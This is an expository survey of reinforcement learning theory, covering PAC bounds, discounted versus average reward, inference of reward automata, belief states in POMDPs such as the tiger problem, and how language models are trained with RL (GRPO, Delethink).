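They tested the algorithm on nine standard benchmarks with 7 to 27,766 states, running each ten times for up to 36 hours. The policies typically reached their final quality in stage 2, after 55 to 569 million samples. On the largest benchmark, the agent had seen only 3.9% of the states. In a problem about philosophers sharing forks, the policy was stable from stage 2, but the bounds on its value began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent was acting well long before the bounds could confirm it.

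The tested program uses a different number of simulations from the one in the proof. The proof has to allow for the rarest transition lying at the end of a long chain of unlikely steps. With 272 states, two actions in each and random exploration on 10% of steps, its stage-2 bound allows for a transition that appears in only one run out of more than 10⁵¹⁷. Palasamudram and colleagues call the resulting number of simulations "astronomically large" and replace it with one that grows with the square of k. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the tested program, though the experiments are good evidence that the approach works on these benchmarks.

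### The same problem without a model

Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, avoid estimating transition probabilities. Their method, Quasar, keeps one number Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the chance of reaching the target after taking a in s. The value is fixed at 1 in target states and 0 in dead ends. After each move to a state s′, the agent updates

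> Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′ and the step size α shrinks with each visit. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values with probability 1, provided that the agent can't avoid the target and the dead ends forever.

The agent doesn't need to know p, but how fast it learns depends on p. Let T be the longest expected time until a run ends. Even with exact updates, the proof guarantees only that each round multiplies the error by at most 1 − 1/T. In the two worlds with p set to one in a million, T is a million, so it takes about 693,000 rounds to guarantee that the error has halved.

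A version of Quasar that replays each run backwards brought the error in the estimated value below 0.01 on all nine of the same benchmarks, while the staged algorithm did so on only two. This is compatible with the earlier results, since the staged algorithm finds good policies well before it estimates their value accurately.

Some of Quasar's speed comes from the choice of benchmarks. On six of the nine, the best chance of success is 1. A first visit overwrites the old estimate, so replaying a single successful run backwards can set the starting state's estimate to 1. Quasar needed between 5 and 215 samples on the five of these six benchmarks with a reported count. On another benchmark, the true value is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 was already close enough. The remaining two are more demanding, and Quasar took about 10,000 samples on one and 10 million on the other. Chang and Bansal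 also merged end components in three of the nine benchmarks before training, which requires knowing which transitions are possible.

### Why discounted reward picks the wrong route

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise discounted reward, which does have PAC guarantees. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, a run that arrives after k steps is worth γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. The agent may therefore prefer a policy that reaches the target sooner but with lower probability.

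Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that leads to the target in one step with probability 0.9 and into a pit otherwise. It can also wait at a door that opens with probability p at each step and always leads to the target. Waiting is better because it succeeds with probability 1. The table shows the expected discounted reward.

| γ | Shortcut | Door, p = 0.01 | Door, p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
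| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.497 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 0.99999999 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

For each door, a large enough γ makes waiting the better choice, but the designer has to know p to choose γ. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward works for all transition probabilities, even if the reward can depend on the whole history, so adding memory to the state doesn't help.

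Suppose an agent can either wait at a door that never opens or take a shortcut that always works. A correct reward must favour the shortcut by some margin. Because of discounting, there is some t for which the first t steps determine the total reward to within half of this margin. Now suppose the door opens so rarely that it almost certainly stays shut for t steps, and the shortcut very rarely fails. The rewards hardly change, so the agent still takes the shortcut, although only waiting is now certain to succeed.

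The long-run average reward doesn't have this defect. If the agent receives 1 at every step after reaching the target and 0 before, its expected long-run average reward equals its probability of reaching the target. The state only needs one added flag to record whether the agent has reached the target.

Objectives that never end, such as visiting a state infinitely often, are harder. Alur and colleagues show that no automaton that reads only the labels can translate "infinitely often" into an average reward that is correct in every world. They left open whether a translation could work if it also used the world's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) provides such a translation for all LTL objectives, and it doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. This makes optimality in the limit possible, but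 average reward has no PAC guarantee either unless the agent has more information about the world.

### What a known automaton adds

The memory has a cost of its own, which depends mainly on whether the agent knows the automaton. Yang and colleagues prove the positive half of their theorem by joining the automaton to the world and applying an existing algorithm for tasks of H steps. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs

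> (|S| |A| H³ / ε² + |S|² |A| H⁴ / ε) · log(1/δ)

samples, where |S| counts the pairs of world state and memory state. Doubling the memory doubles the first term and quadruples the second. The definition of PAC learning allows even a doubly exponential automaton, because it treats the objective as fixed.

This bound doesn't use the fact that the world behaves the same way in every memory state. An agent that knows the automaton and can see its inputs only has to learn the world's own transitions, as in the method of Trapasso and colleagues.

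The lamp and bell example has 1,000 world states, four actions and 1,024 memory states. At 100 samples for each combination of state and action, an agent that treats every pair of world state and memory state as a separate state needs about 410 million samples. An agent that uses the same world dynamics for every memory state needs 400,000. The planner still has to work through the larger model, which takes computing time but no extra data.

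Hau and Abate use this in a planner that tracks how likely different transition probabilities are, given what the agent has seen. In a finite world, the planner only needs to count the observed transitions for each world state and action, and the automaton requires no additional counts.

An agent can reuse what it learns from one objective on others. In *PlatoLTL*, Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) train a single policy for many LTL formulas in simulated robotics tasks. The policy receives a description of the remaining steps, such as which object to pick up next and which places to avoid. They also reward the agent for getting closer to the next step, in a form that doesn't change which policy is best. In their hardest environment, these two additions raised success rates from near zero to between 75% and 97%.

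### When the agent has to find the automaton

Sometimes the agent finds out only whether a run earned the reward and must work out the rule itself. Gaon and Brafman combine ordinary reinforcement learning with two methods for inferring automata.

The first method, L*, comes from Dana Angluin's 1987 work. It uses the rule for the smallest memory, which says that two histories need different memory states if some continuation separates them. In the coffee corridor, three continuations are enough to find all four memory states. The table shows whether the robot has succeeded after each combination of history and continuation.

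| History so far | Nothing more | Office | Desk, then office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no | yes |
| Desk | no | yes | yes |
| Desk, then office | yes | yes | yes |
| Office | no | no | no |

All four rows differ, so each history needs its own memory state. L* fills in such a table using queries about whether particular sequences succeed. It then builds a candidate automaton and queries for a counterexample. The number of queries is polynomial in the size of the smallest automaton.

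L* assumes a teacher who can answer these questions, but Gaon and Brafman's agent has to answer them by acting. It checks a sequence by trying to produce it, and looks for a counterexample by searching its past runs and continuing to explore. In their grid world, moves work as intended only 60% of the time, so a particular sequence of ten moves succeeds about once in 165 attempts. After a set number of failed attempts, their program records the sequence as unrewarded, which may be wrong.

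The second method, EDSM, uses whatever runs the agent has collected. It starts with a tree that has a separate memory state for each distinct initial segment of those runs, then merges states as long as no rewarded history shares a state with an unrewarded one. It prefers merges supported by many examples. A wrong merge early on can cause errors in the rest of the automaton.

Which method did better depended on the environment and the reward. With a single world state and several levers, the agent could produce any sequence, and L* did much better. In the grid world, Gaon and Brafman rewarded the robot for picking fruit after cleaning all the stains. Combined with a learner that models the world, EDSM came close to the best policy after about 8 million steps, compared with 2 million when the agent knew the automaton. L* made little progress because the agent rarely managed to produce the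 sequences L* needed to test. When the reward instead required two moves to the right just before picking a fruit, L* found the best policy and EDSM got stuck.

Gaon and Brafman prove that the version with L* converges to an optimal policy in the limit if a finite automaton can describe the reward and the agent never stops trying every action. When the automaton changes, an agent that models the world can keep its estimated transition probabilities and update only its model of what earns a reward.

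### Why finding the smallest automaton is hard

If the objective is known, its automaton is easy to minimize. With only a list of successful and unsuccessful runs, finding the smallest automaton that fits them is NP-hard, as E. Mark Gold showed in 1978. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can PAC-learn automata from examples at all.

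Computation is more of an obstacle to learning the automaton than data is. There are at most 4¹² × 2⁴, or about 268 million, automata with four memory states and three possible inputs, like the one for the corridor. By a standard counting argument, 218 labelled runs are enough to have 90% confidence that any such automaton that fits them all will classify at least 90% of new runs correctly. For 1,024 memory states and the four possible inputs from the lamp and the bell, about 291,000 runs are enough.

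These figures assume the new runs come from the same source as the old ones. A learning agent breaks this assumption as soon as it changes its policy. Success may also be so rare that an automaton that rejects everything is right 90% of the time. The agent therefore needs successful runs, but it may not produce any until it has some idea of the rule. Gaon and Brafman see better exploration as the most interesting open question.

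### Noise, hidden states and watching an expert

Noisy rewards also cause problems for these methods. If the same history earns 0.9 once and 1.1 another time, no deterministic automaton with exact rewards fits both. If two histories that should share a memory state earn slightly different amounts, the method may give them separate states. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes earlier inference methods as fragile for this reason and lets the automaton's rewards be random.

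Hidden world states are another difficulty. Earlier work pointed out that the smallest automaton for the rewards isn't always the best one in this setting. It may merge two histories that earn the same reward but lead to different observations, and the agent may need that difference to act well. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) addresses this problem by inferring separate automata for the rewards and for what the agent will observe next.

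In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the automaton from only the states an agent visits and its policy, without rewards, labels or any record of the agent's memory. They determine what data is sufficient to recover the automaton. To reduce the data needed, a second version of the method queries extensions of particular trajectories. They demonstrate the method in several grid worlds.

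Such data can reveal memory only where the agent acts on it. A coffee robot that heads left from cell 3 on its first visit and right on its second must be keeping track of something. The player of the toy keyboard needs no memory, so a record of its behavior wouldn't show that judging the tune requires memory.

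## The tiger behind one of two doors: targets set in the agent's beliefs

The agents so far could see the world state, even when they had to learn how the world behaves. An agent that can't see the state needs memory to work out the current state, as well as what happened earlier. This memory is usually a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible world state. A goal can then be a set of world states or a set of beliefs, and an agent can reach a target set of beliefs while being wrong about the world.

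The standard example comes from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998). An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward adds 10 to the agent's score, and opening the door with the tiger subtracts 100. The agent can also listen, which subtracts 1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind one of the two doors at random and the game starts again.

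The tiger problem is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). A POMDP is an MDP with a set of observations and a probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The tiger problem has two hidden states, three actions and two observations.

### Updating the belief

Let b(s) be the probability the agent gives to state s. After taking action a and observing o, the agent's new belief is

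> b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a).

The sum is the probability of arriving in s′, calculated before the observation. Multiplying it by O(o | s′, a) gives the probability of both arriving in s′ and observing o. Dividing by the total probability of o makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the sum is the old belief. If the agent starts at 0.5 and hears the tiger on the left, the two products are 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 for left and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for right. They total 0.5, so the new belief in "left" is 0.425/0.5 = 0.85.

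Each sound from the left multiplies the odds that the tiger is behind the left door by 0.85/0.15 = 17/3, and each sound from the right divides them by the same number. The belief therefore depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than from the other. The table shows the belief for each difference.

| Lead of one side | Belief that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door | Average listens to first reach this lead on either side |
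|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.9945 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best long-run plan is to listen until the tiger has been heard on one side two more times than on the other, and then open the other door. Waiting for a lead of three would earn more per door opened (about 5.2 instead of 4.0, after subtracting the penalty for listening), but it takes longer, so it earns less per step (0.98 instead of 1.08). If listening is right only 65% of the time, the best plan is to wait for a lead of five.

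### Why the belief can replace the history

After ten listens there are 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible beliefs. Keeping only the belief loses nothing useful. The current belief and the action determine the probability of each next observation and the belief that follows it. By induction, two histories with the same belief give every later sequence of observations the same probability, given the same actions. They also give each action the same expected reward, Σₛ b(s)R(s, a).

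Beliefs therefore work as the states of an ordinary MDP, and the best policy for this "belief MDP" is the best policy for the original problem. Remembering only the most likely world state would not be enough. The tiger is probably on the left at both 0.85 and 0.970, but the agent should listen again at 0.85 and open the right-hand door at 0.970.

### When the hidden past matters

A belief about the present world state isn't always enough for a history-dependent objective. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. The robot knows where it is, but not whether the automaton tracking its task is in the state "no gold yet" or "has gold".

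The remedy is to form the product of world and automaton, as for the coffee robot, and to keep a belief over the pairs. With the labelling function L and the automaton's update δ, the rule becomes

> b′(s′, q′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s, q),

where the sum runs over all pairs (s, q) with δ(q, L(s′)) = q′. Li and colleagues prove that the robot's problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden states are such pairs. If the agent can always see the automaton's inputs, it knows q and needs a belief only about s.

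Keeping separate beliefs about the world and the automaton can produce large errors. Suppose a cell contains gold with probability 0.3. After one dig, the robot has gold with probability 0.3. A second dig in the same cell adds nothing, because the cell either yields gold every time or never does. But a program that treats the digs as independent raises the probability to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after two digs and to 0.97 after ten. A belief over pairs of world and automaton states avoids this error because it tracks "this cell has gold" and "the robot has gold" jointly.

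In Li and colleagues' experiments, robots trained with the independent update repeatedly dug in the same cell. In another test, a cleaning robot often stayed in the hallway and never entered the kitchen, while its estimated probability that someone had already done the chores kept rising. A version trained to predict the automaton state directly from the history did about as well as a robot given the true labels.

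The same error matters if the reward depends on the belief. Parac and colleagues reward an agent that has noisy sensors according to the change in its belief that the automaton is in a final state. If the belief is correct, these changes add up, on average, to the true probability of success. If the robot were rewarded for the increase in its belief that it has gold, the independent update would give it 0.3 for the first dig and another 0.21 for the pointless second one.

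### Reaching a target without seeing it

In *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer (2020) plan for LTL objectives using beliefs over pairs of world state and automaton state. The target is still a set of these pairs, but the agent can't observe whether it has reached it. In one example, a robot has to collect a good rock and then leave, but it doesn't know in advance which rocks are good. On a small map, its best chance of success is about 75%, since all the rocks may be bad.

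Bouton and colleagues take the target set for endless objectives from the end components of the fully visible world, as in the guard robot's building. This step isn't valid in general. Suppose the tiger agent must open the door with the reward infinitely often and never open the tiger's door, and that its hearing is no better than a coin toss. An agent that could see the tiger would always succeed, so every state in which the tiger's door has stayed shut belongs to the target set. The agent starts inside that set, so its calculated chance of success is 1, but its true chance is 0 because it has to keep opening doors and picks the wrong one half the time. Entering an end component guarantees success only if the agent can follow a strategy for staying there using the information it has. The problem doesn't arise for objectives that a finite history can complete, such as collecting the rock.

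### From two states to infinitely many

With two hidden states, every number between 0 and 1 is a possible belief. With n hidden states, a belief consists of n − 1 independent numbers. Rounding doesn't help much. If the agent rounds each probability to a whole percent, there are 101 possible beliefs for two hidden states and about 4.3 trillion for ten.

When the number of steps is fixed, a planner can avoid listing beliefs. A plan for t steps is a tree that gives the next action for each possible observation. The tiger problem has 3 plans for one step, 27 for two and 14,348,907 for four. A plan's value is a weighted average of its values in the hidden states, so plotting it against the belief gives a straight line. The best value at each belief is the highest of these lines, and the planner can discard every plan whose line is never the highest. For two steps, Kaelbling and colleagues keep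 five of the 27 plans. All five begin by listening, because opening a door first would leave the agent with one step and no information about the tiger's new location.

In the worst case this pruning isn't enough. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is no larger than the size of the problem's description. The same task for an MDP takes polynomial time. As of 1998, the exact algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues was impractical once a problem had around 15 hidden states and 15 observations.

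Without a deadline, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) prove in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. If an agent observes nothing, its plan is a fixed list of actions. A program can test every list in turn and will eventually find one that exceeds the threshold if it exists. If none exists, the search runs forever, and no program can recognise all such cases. The proof adapts an earlier result about automata that change state at random.

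The journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, applies the result broadly to agents that have no fixed horizon and only probabilistic information about the state. It also covers discounted rewards, where a planner can still get as close to the best value as it likes by ignoring everything after a late enough step. Without discounting, even approximating the probability of reaching a target is undecidable.

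Restricting the agent's memory makes the question decidable again. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* considers policies with and without memory and places the decidable cases in exponential-time classes. The question also becomes decidable if we ask only whether a policy can reach the goal at all, instead of how likely it is to do so. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) proves this for ordinary POMDPs. A planner then only has to track which hidden states are still possible, not their exact probabilities, and n states have only 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets.

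Practical planners focus on beliefs the agent is likely to encounter. The planner Bouton and colleagues use samples such beliefs and returns a lower and an upper bound on the chance of success. They suggest that unlimited computing time would bring the bounds as close together as desired, but this can't hold for every problem, because approximating the chance of success is undecidable in general.

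The method still handles some large problems well, such as a rock-collecting problem with 12,545 hidden states that it solved in under 90 seconds. But a drone problem with only 2,402 hidden states took three and a half hours and ran out of memory before reaching the required precision. The number of states doesn't predict difficulty well here because the drone's belief about an unseen opponent spreads over many positions at once.

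### Remembering only recent observations

A simpler approximation keeps a window of the last m observations and the actions between them. The windows become the states of a finite MDP, and the agent needs no model to compute them.

A window works well if old observations stop mattering. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, call this property *filter stability*. It means that two agents with different beliefs who then take the same actions and make the same observations move closer together by at least a fixed proportion ρ at each step. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, using a window of length m costs at most

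> 4(1 − ρ)ᵐ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)²,

which shrinks exponentially with m. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) had already tied the loss from a finite window to filter stability, and *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) proves exponential decay under weaker conditions for continuous states.

The constants can make such a bound useless in practice. Jordan and Kamgarpour guarantee ρ = Sαβ, where S is the number of hidden states, α the smallest transition probability and β the smallest observation probability. Their test problem has two hidden states, α = 0.05 and β = 0.025, so ρ is 0.0025. With γ = 0.9, the values of any two policies differ by at most 20, but the bound doesn't fall below 20 until the window reaches about 1,200 steps. Their simulations showed steady improvement with windows of one to five steps.

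The data requirement also grows exponentially with m. In the test problem, each additional step in the window multiplies the data the guarantee requires by more than 14,400. For a fixed window, though, the requirement grows no faster with the desired accuracy than it does for an ordinary MDP. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because learning in a general POMDP can take exponentially many samples, even with unlimited computing power. For example, a lock that opens only after a secret sequence of ten moves, with three choices for each move and no feedback along the way, has 59,049 sequences to try.

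For learners that use such windows, Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, separates the error due to the limited family of functions the learner can represent from the error due to finite memory. The error due to finite memory again depends on filter stability.

The tiger problem falls outside Jordan and Kamgarpour's guarantee, which assumes that every hidden state can follow every other after any action. The tiger stays put while the agent listens, so α is 0. The loss can still be calculated directly. An agent that remembers only the last two sounds and acts as soon as they agree will open a door after "left, right, right", when the correct belief that the tiger is on the right is only 0.85. It chooses the correct door 95.2% of the time and earns 0.67 per step, compared with 97.0% and 1.08 for the best plan. The best plan needs only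 a counter with three values (left ahead by one, even, right ahead by one).

The guarantee also fails for most automata, for the same reason. Once the coffee robot has failed, it can't return to "no order", and an order taken a thousand steps ago matters as much as one taken just now. If the automaton's inputs are visible, it makes more sense to store its state separately and use a window only for the hidden part of the world.

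### Being sure and being right

Suppose the agent's goal is to be at least 95% sure where the tiger is. The target set contains every belief that gives one door a probability of at least 0.95. An agent that keeps listening enters this set with probability 1, as soon as it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other. In 3% of runs the tiger is actually behind the other door, but those runs still meet the objective.

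If the goal is instead to open the door without the tiger, the same agent succeeds 97% of the time. More listening raises this figure but never to 100%. When the target is a set of world states, a belief's value is the total probability it gives to those states, so any increase in that probability is an improvement. With a target set of beliefs, all that matters is whether the agent's belief is in the set. Going from 0.970 to 0.9945 gains nothing because both beliefs are in it, and an agent that only wants to be sure has no reason to open a door afterwards. If the agent listened once more after a lead of two, there would be a 17% chance of hearing the sound from the other side, which would take its belief back out of the target set.

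Rewards in the belief MDP equal the true expected rewards if the agent's model is correct, because its beliefs then give the true probabilities of the hidden states. Kaelbling and colleagues use this argument to answer the concern that belief rewards have the same defect, since the agent appears to earn them merely for believing that it is in a good state. If the model is wrong, the two rewards can differ. An agent that assumes 85% accuracy when its hearing is only 65% accurate still stops at a lead of two and calculates a belief of 0.970. It reaches its target set of beliefs in every run but is wrong in 22% of them.

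Flint's test of recovery from disturbances also gives different results for the two kinds of target. If someone secretly swapped the tiger and the reward after the agent had become 97% sure, the agent's belief would stay in the target set, although it would now be wrong 97% of the time. The agent would never find out, because it has stopped listening. Flint's builders repair a broken wall because their target is the house itself, and they can see the damage.

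### Why listening can't guarantee a chosen answer

An agent that listens is certain to reach the goal of being sure *which* door hides the tiger, but it reaches the goal of being sure that the tiger is behind the left door only about half the time.

This is because the expected value of the next belief equals the present belief, which makes the belief a *martingale*. At 0.85, for example, the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.745 and raises the belief to 0.970. With probability 0.255 it comes from the right and lowers the belief to 0.5. The average is 0.745 × 0.970 + 0.255 × 0.5 = 0.85. In general, averaging P(left | o) over the observations o, weighted by their probabilities, gives P(left).

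Now let the agent start at 0.5 and stop if its belief in "left" ever reaches 0.95. Let x be the chance that this happens within some number of steps. The average belief at the end is still 0.5. The runs that reached the threshold contribute at least 0.95x to that average, and the others can't contribute a negative amount, so

> 0.95x ≤ 0.5, and therefore x ≤ 0.526.

This holds for any number of steps and any rule about when to listen. In the tiger problem, the belief jumps from 0.85 to 0.970, so the limit is 0.5/0.970 = 0.516. An agent that keeps listening until it succeeds reaches this limit exactly. If the tiger is on the left, the agent eventually gets its lead of two. If the tiger is on the right, it gets that lead with probability (3/17)² ≈ 0.031. The total probability of success is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.031 ≈ 0.516.

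The argument requires a fact that the agent can't change. In the full game, opening a door moves the tiger, so the agent can get around the limit. Whenever it becomes sure that the tiger is on the right, it opens the left-hand door, usually collects the reward, and starts again with a new tiger. After two tigers on average, it is at least 95% sure that the current one is on the left. Honest updating permits this because the agent changes the world until the desired belief is justified. The limit also assumes that only sounds can change the belief, so it doesn't cover an agent that can falsify its record of the sounds.

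### Stating both kinds of goal

Sometimes the two kinds of target coincide. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells in which only the goal cell looks different. The agent starts with a probability of one third for each ordinary cell. Its moves go the intended way 90% of the time, and after two moves east without seeing the goal, it is 74% sure that it is in the easternmost cell, just beyond the goal. If so, it must have started there, because it would have seen the goal on the way from any other cell. When the agent reaches the goal cell, it sees the goal and its belief that it is there jumps to 1, so it arrives and knows that it has arrived at the same time.

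When an agent can't see whether it has reached its target, a designer may want it to know something before it acts. In *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez use sets of beliefs as goals and subgoals in planning for a mobile robot with arms. Looking around becomes a step in the plan because it moves the robot's belief into the set that the next action requires. The researchers demonstrated the method in simulation and on a real robot.

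*Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) defines a language with separate terms for beliefs and hidden states, so one formula can include both. In the paper's example, an agent repeatedly tosses one of three coins that land heads at different rates. It must keep tossing until the entropy of its belief falls below a limit, and then name the most likely coin. In the tiger problem, being at least 95% sure of the tiger's location corresponds to an entropy of at most about 0.29 bits.

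Anyone with the model can calculate the agent's beliefs from a record of its actions and observations, and so check the belief conditions exactly. The same record gives only a probability that the conditions on hidden states were met. A designer who wants the tiger's door to stay shut can therefore require the agent to be 95% sure before opening a door, and can verify that it was, but the formula still needs a separate condition that the agent not open the tiger's door.

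## A language model whose state is its whole text so far

The tiger agent can replace its history with a single number, but developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually keep the whole history as the state.

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In this kind of training, the model answers many prompts, a program or a person scores the finished answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

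### Writing as an MDP

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, describe the usual model:

- The state is the prompt followed by all the tokens written so far.
- The action is the next token.
- The next state is the old text with the new token at the end, with probability 1.
- The run ends when the model writes a special end token or reaches a length limit.
- The reward is 0 until the run ends and then depends on the finished text.

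*From r to Q* (2024) had already defined states and actions this way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that all the randomness comes from the model's own choice of tokens. This setup is the full-history construction applied to a world that contains only the text.

Suppose a teacher wants an essay that defines every technical term before using it. The teacher can check this from the finished text, but not from an unordered list of its words. Let G be the set of finished texts the teacher would accept. By the proof for full histories, a run enters G exactly when the teacher accepts the essay, and the same holds for any other yes-or-no judgment of the whole text. If the teacher gives marks instead, the marks define a score on final states.

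In practice, the verdict often depends on only a small part of the text. In the setup Samineni and colleagues describe, a checker gives a reward of 1 if the correct solution appears at the end and 0 otherwise. A text that reaches the correct answer after a page of faulty reasoning is therefore in the target set. The model still needs the earlier text to continue its reasoning.

### Counting the texts

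With 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length texts. Shorter texts add about 0.001% to the total.

Even a much smaller agent has too many histories to list. With 10 possible observations and 4 actions, each step can go 40 ways, so 20 steps give 40²⁰ ≈ 10³² histories. A computer checking a billion per second would need about 3.5 million billion years.

A single text still takes only about 17,000 bits to write down, at about 17 bits per token. The length limit also makes every objective of this kind finitary, so a PAC guarantee exists in principle, but a sample bound polynomial in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ is useless in practice.

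### Why training works anyway

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) train a small model for 1,000 steps, with 1,024 answers per step and up to about 24,000 tokens per answer. The model passes through at most 25 billion states. Each prompt recurs because the program samples eight answers to it, and some common openings may recur too, but hardly any later state occurs twice.

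A learner with a separate table entry for each text would learn almost nothing from this. A neural network uses the same parameters to compute the next token for every text. If training makes the model more likely to check its arithmetic in one answer, it also changes the model's predictions for other texts that the network processes in a similar way, including texts it has never seen.

The model has also already been trained to predict large amounts of human writing, so it starts out giving most of its probability to plausible texts. The number of plausible texts is still unmanageable, since even two plausible tokens at each position would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰¹ of them. But because of this earlier training, the model sometimes succeeds before the new training starts, which gives the algorithm something to reinforce.

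Hutter's objection that no history ever repeats therefore applies to learners that treat every history separately, and a large number of histories doesn't by itself rule out learning. Using full histories can still make learning harder, because a network may generalise poorly from one history to another.

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) first tests this on a combination lock with ten positions and two actions. The right action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. A small network that reads the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps. A network that reads the list of past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000 steps.

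They then trained language models on three puzzles: Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs). The table shows the average success rate of a model with 4 billion parameters.

| What the model reads before each move | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| First board and all moves so far | 93.5% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| All boards and moves so far | 91.1% | 57.4% | 44.4% |
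| Current board only | 97.1% | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Someone who knows the rules can work out the current board from any of these inputs. The models that read only the board do best because they don't have to learn that many different sequences of moves lead to the same position. The model in the second row receives the current board along with the history, and the extra history makes it worse.

These results probably overstate the problem for ordinary language models. Yuan and Xie didn't let the models reason in writing before a move, because a model that can do so tends to write out future boards. So a model whose state is its full history can write a compact state into its own text.

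### One score for thousands of tokens

A final score shows whether an answer succeeded, but not which tokens were responsible. A common training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), gives every token in an answer the same credit. It samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a correct answer then gets about 1.7, and every token in a wrong answer gets about −0.6.

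A pointless detour in a correct answer therefore gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Some of these errors in credit cancel out over many answers, because useful steps appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

Samineni and colleagues argue that this kind of training barely uses the MDP's many steps. It treats the whole answer as one choice, and the update in effect fine-tunes the model on its own answers, with positive weights for the correct ones and negative weights for the rest. In their experiments, fine-tuning the model directly this way performed about as well as GRPO. The argument doesn't cover methods that estimate the value of unfinished texts and so give different tokens different credit.

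The problem grows with length. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports answers of about 500 tokens for easy mathematics and more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. In one software-repair test, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one wrong command in the third turn, equal credit also penalises dozens of sensible actions after it.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that giving feedback on each step, rather than only a final score, reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about n/ln n for a chain of n steps, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from final scores is statistically no harder than learning from feedback on each step, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, if the data cover the relevant states and actions well enough.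 The two results are compatible because n/ln n grows more slowly than n, so it falls within the polynomial factors that the second result allows. But the condition on the data is hard to meet when every state is a whole text, because the data must then cover the texts themselves.

Yuan and Xie's puzzle results suggest that credit for individual moves matters a lot in practice. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter model with the exact merit of each move instead of a final score, the version that reads only moves solved 54.8% of the Futoshiki puzzles, up from 0.1%. The version that reads the board solved 64.8%. The gap remained large for a smaller model on Sudoku, which solved 28.9% of the puzzles when reading only moves and 83.4% when reading the board.

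### Replacing the text with a bounded state

Long texts also take a lot of computation to process, because most language models compare each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the length. Aghajohari and colleagues avoid this growth with a method called Delethink, which changes the MDP. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens, and then the program deletes everything except the prompt, the first hundred or so tokens and the last 4,000. The model writes another 4,000 tokens from there, and the cycle repeats. With five such chunks, it can write 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens without having more than about 8,000 of them in its state at once.

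The model has to learn to write down, before each deletion, whatever it will need later. On mathematics competitions, it matched or beat a model trained with the full 24,000 tokens in view. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with answers averaging around 96,000 tokens would take 7 months instead of 27 on a single H100 chip. Chunks of 4,000 tokens worked almost as well as chunks of 8,000, but chunks of 2,000 were clearly worse.

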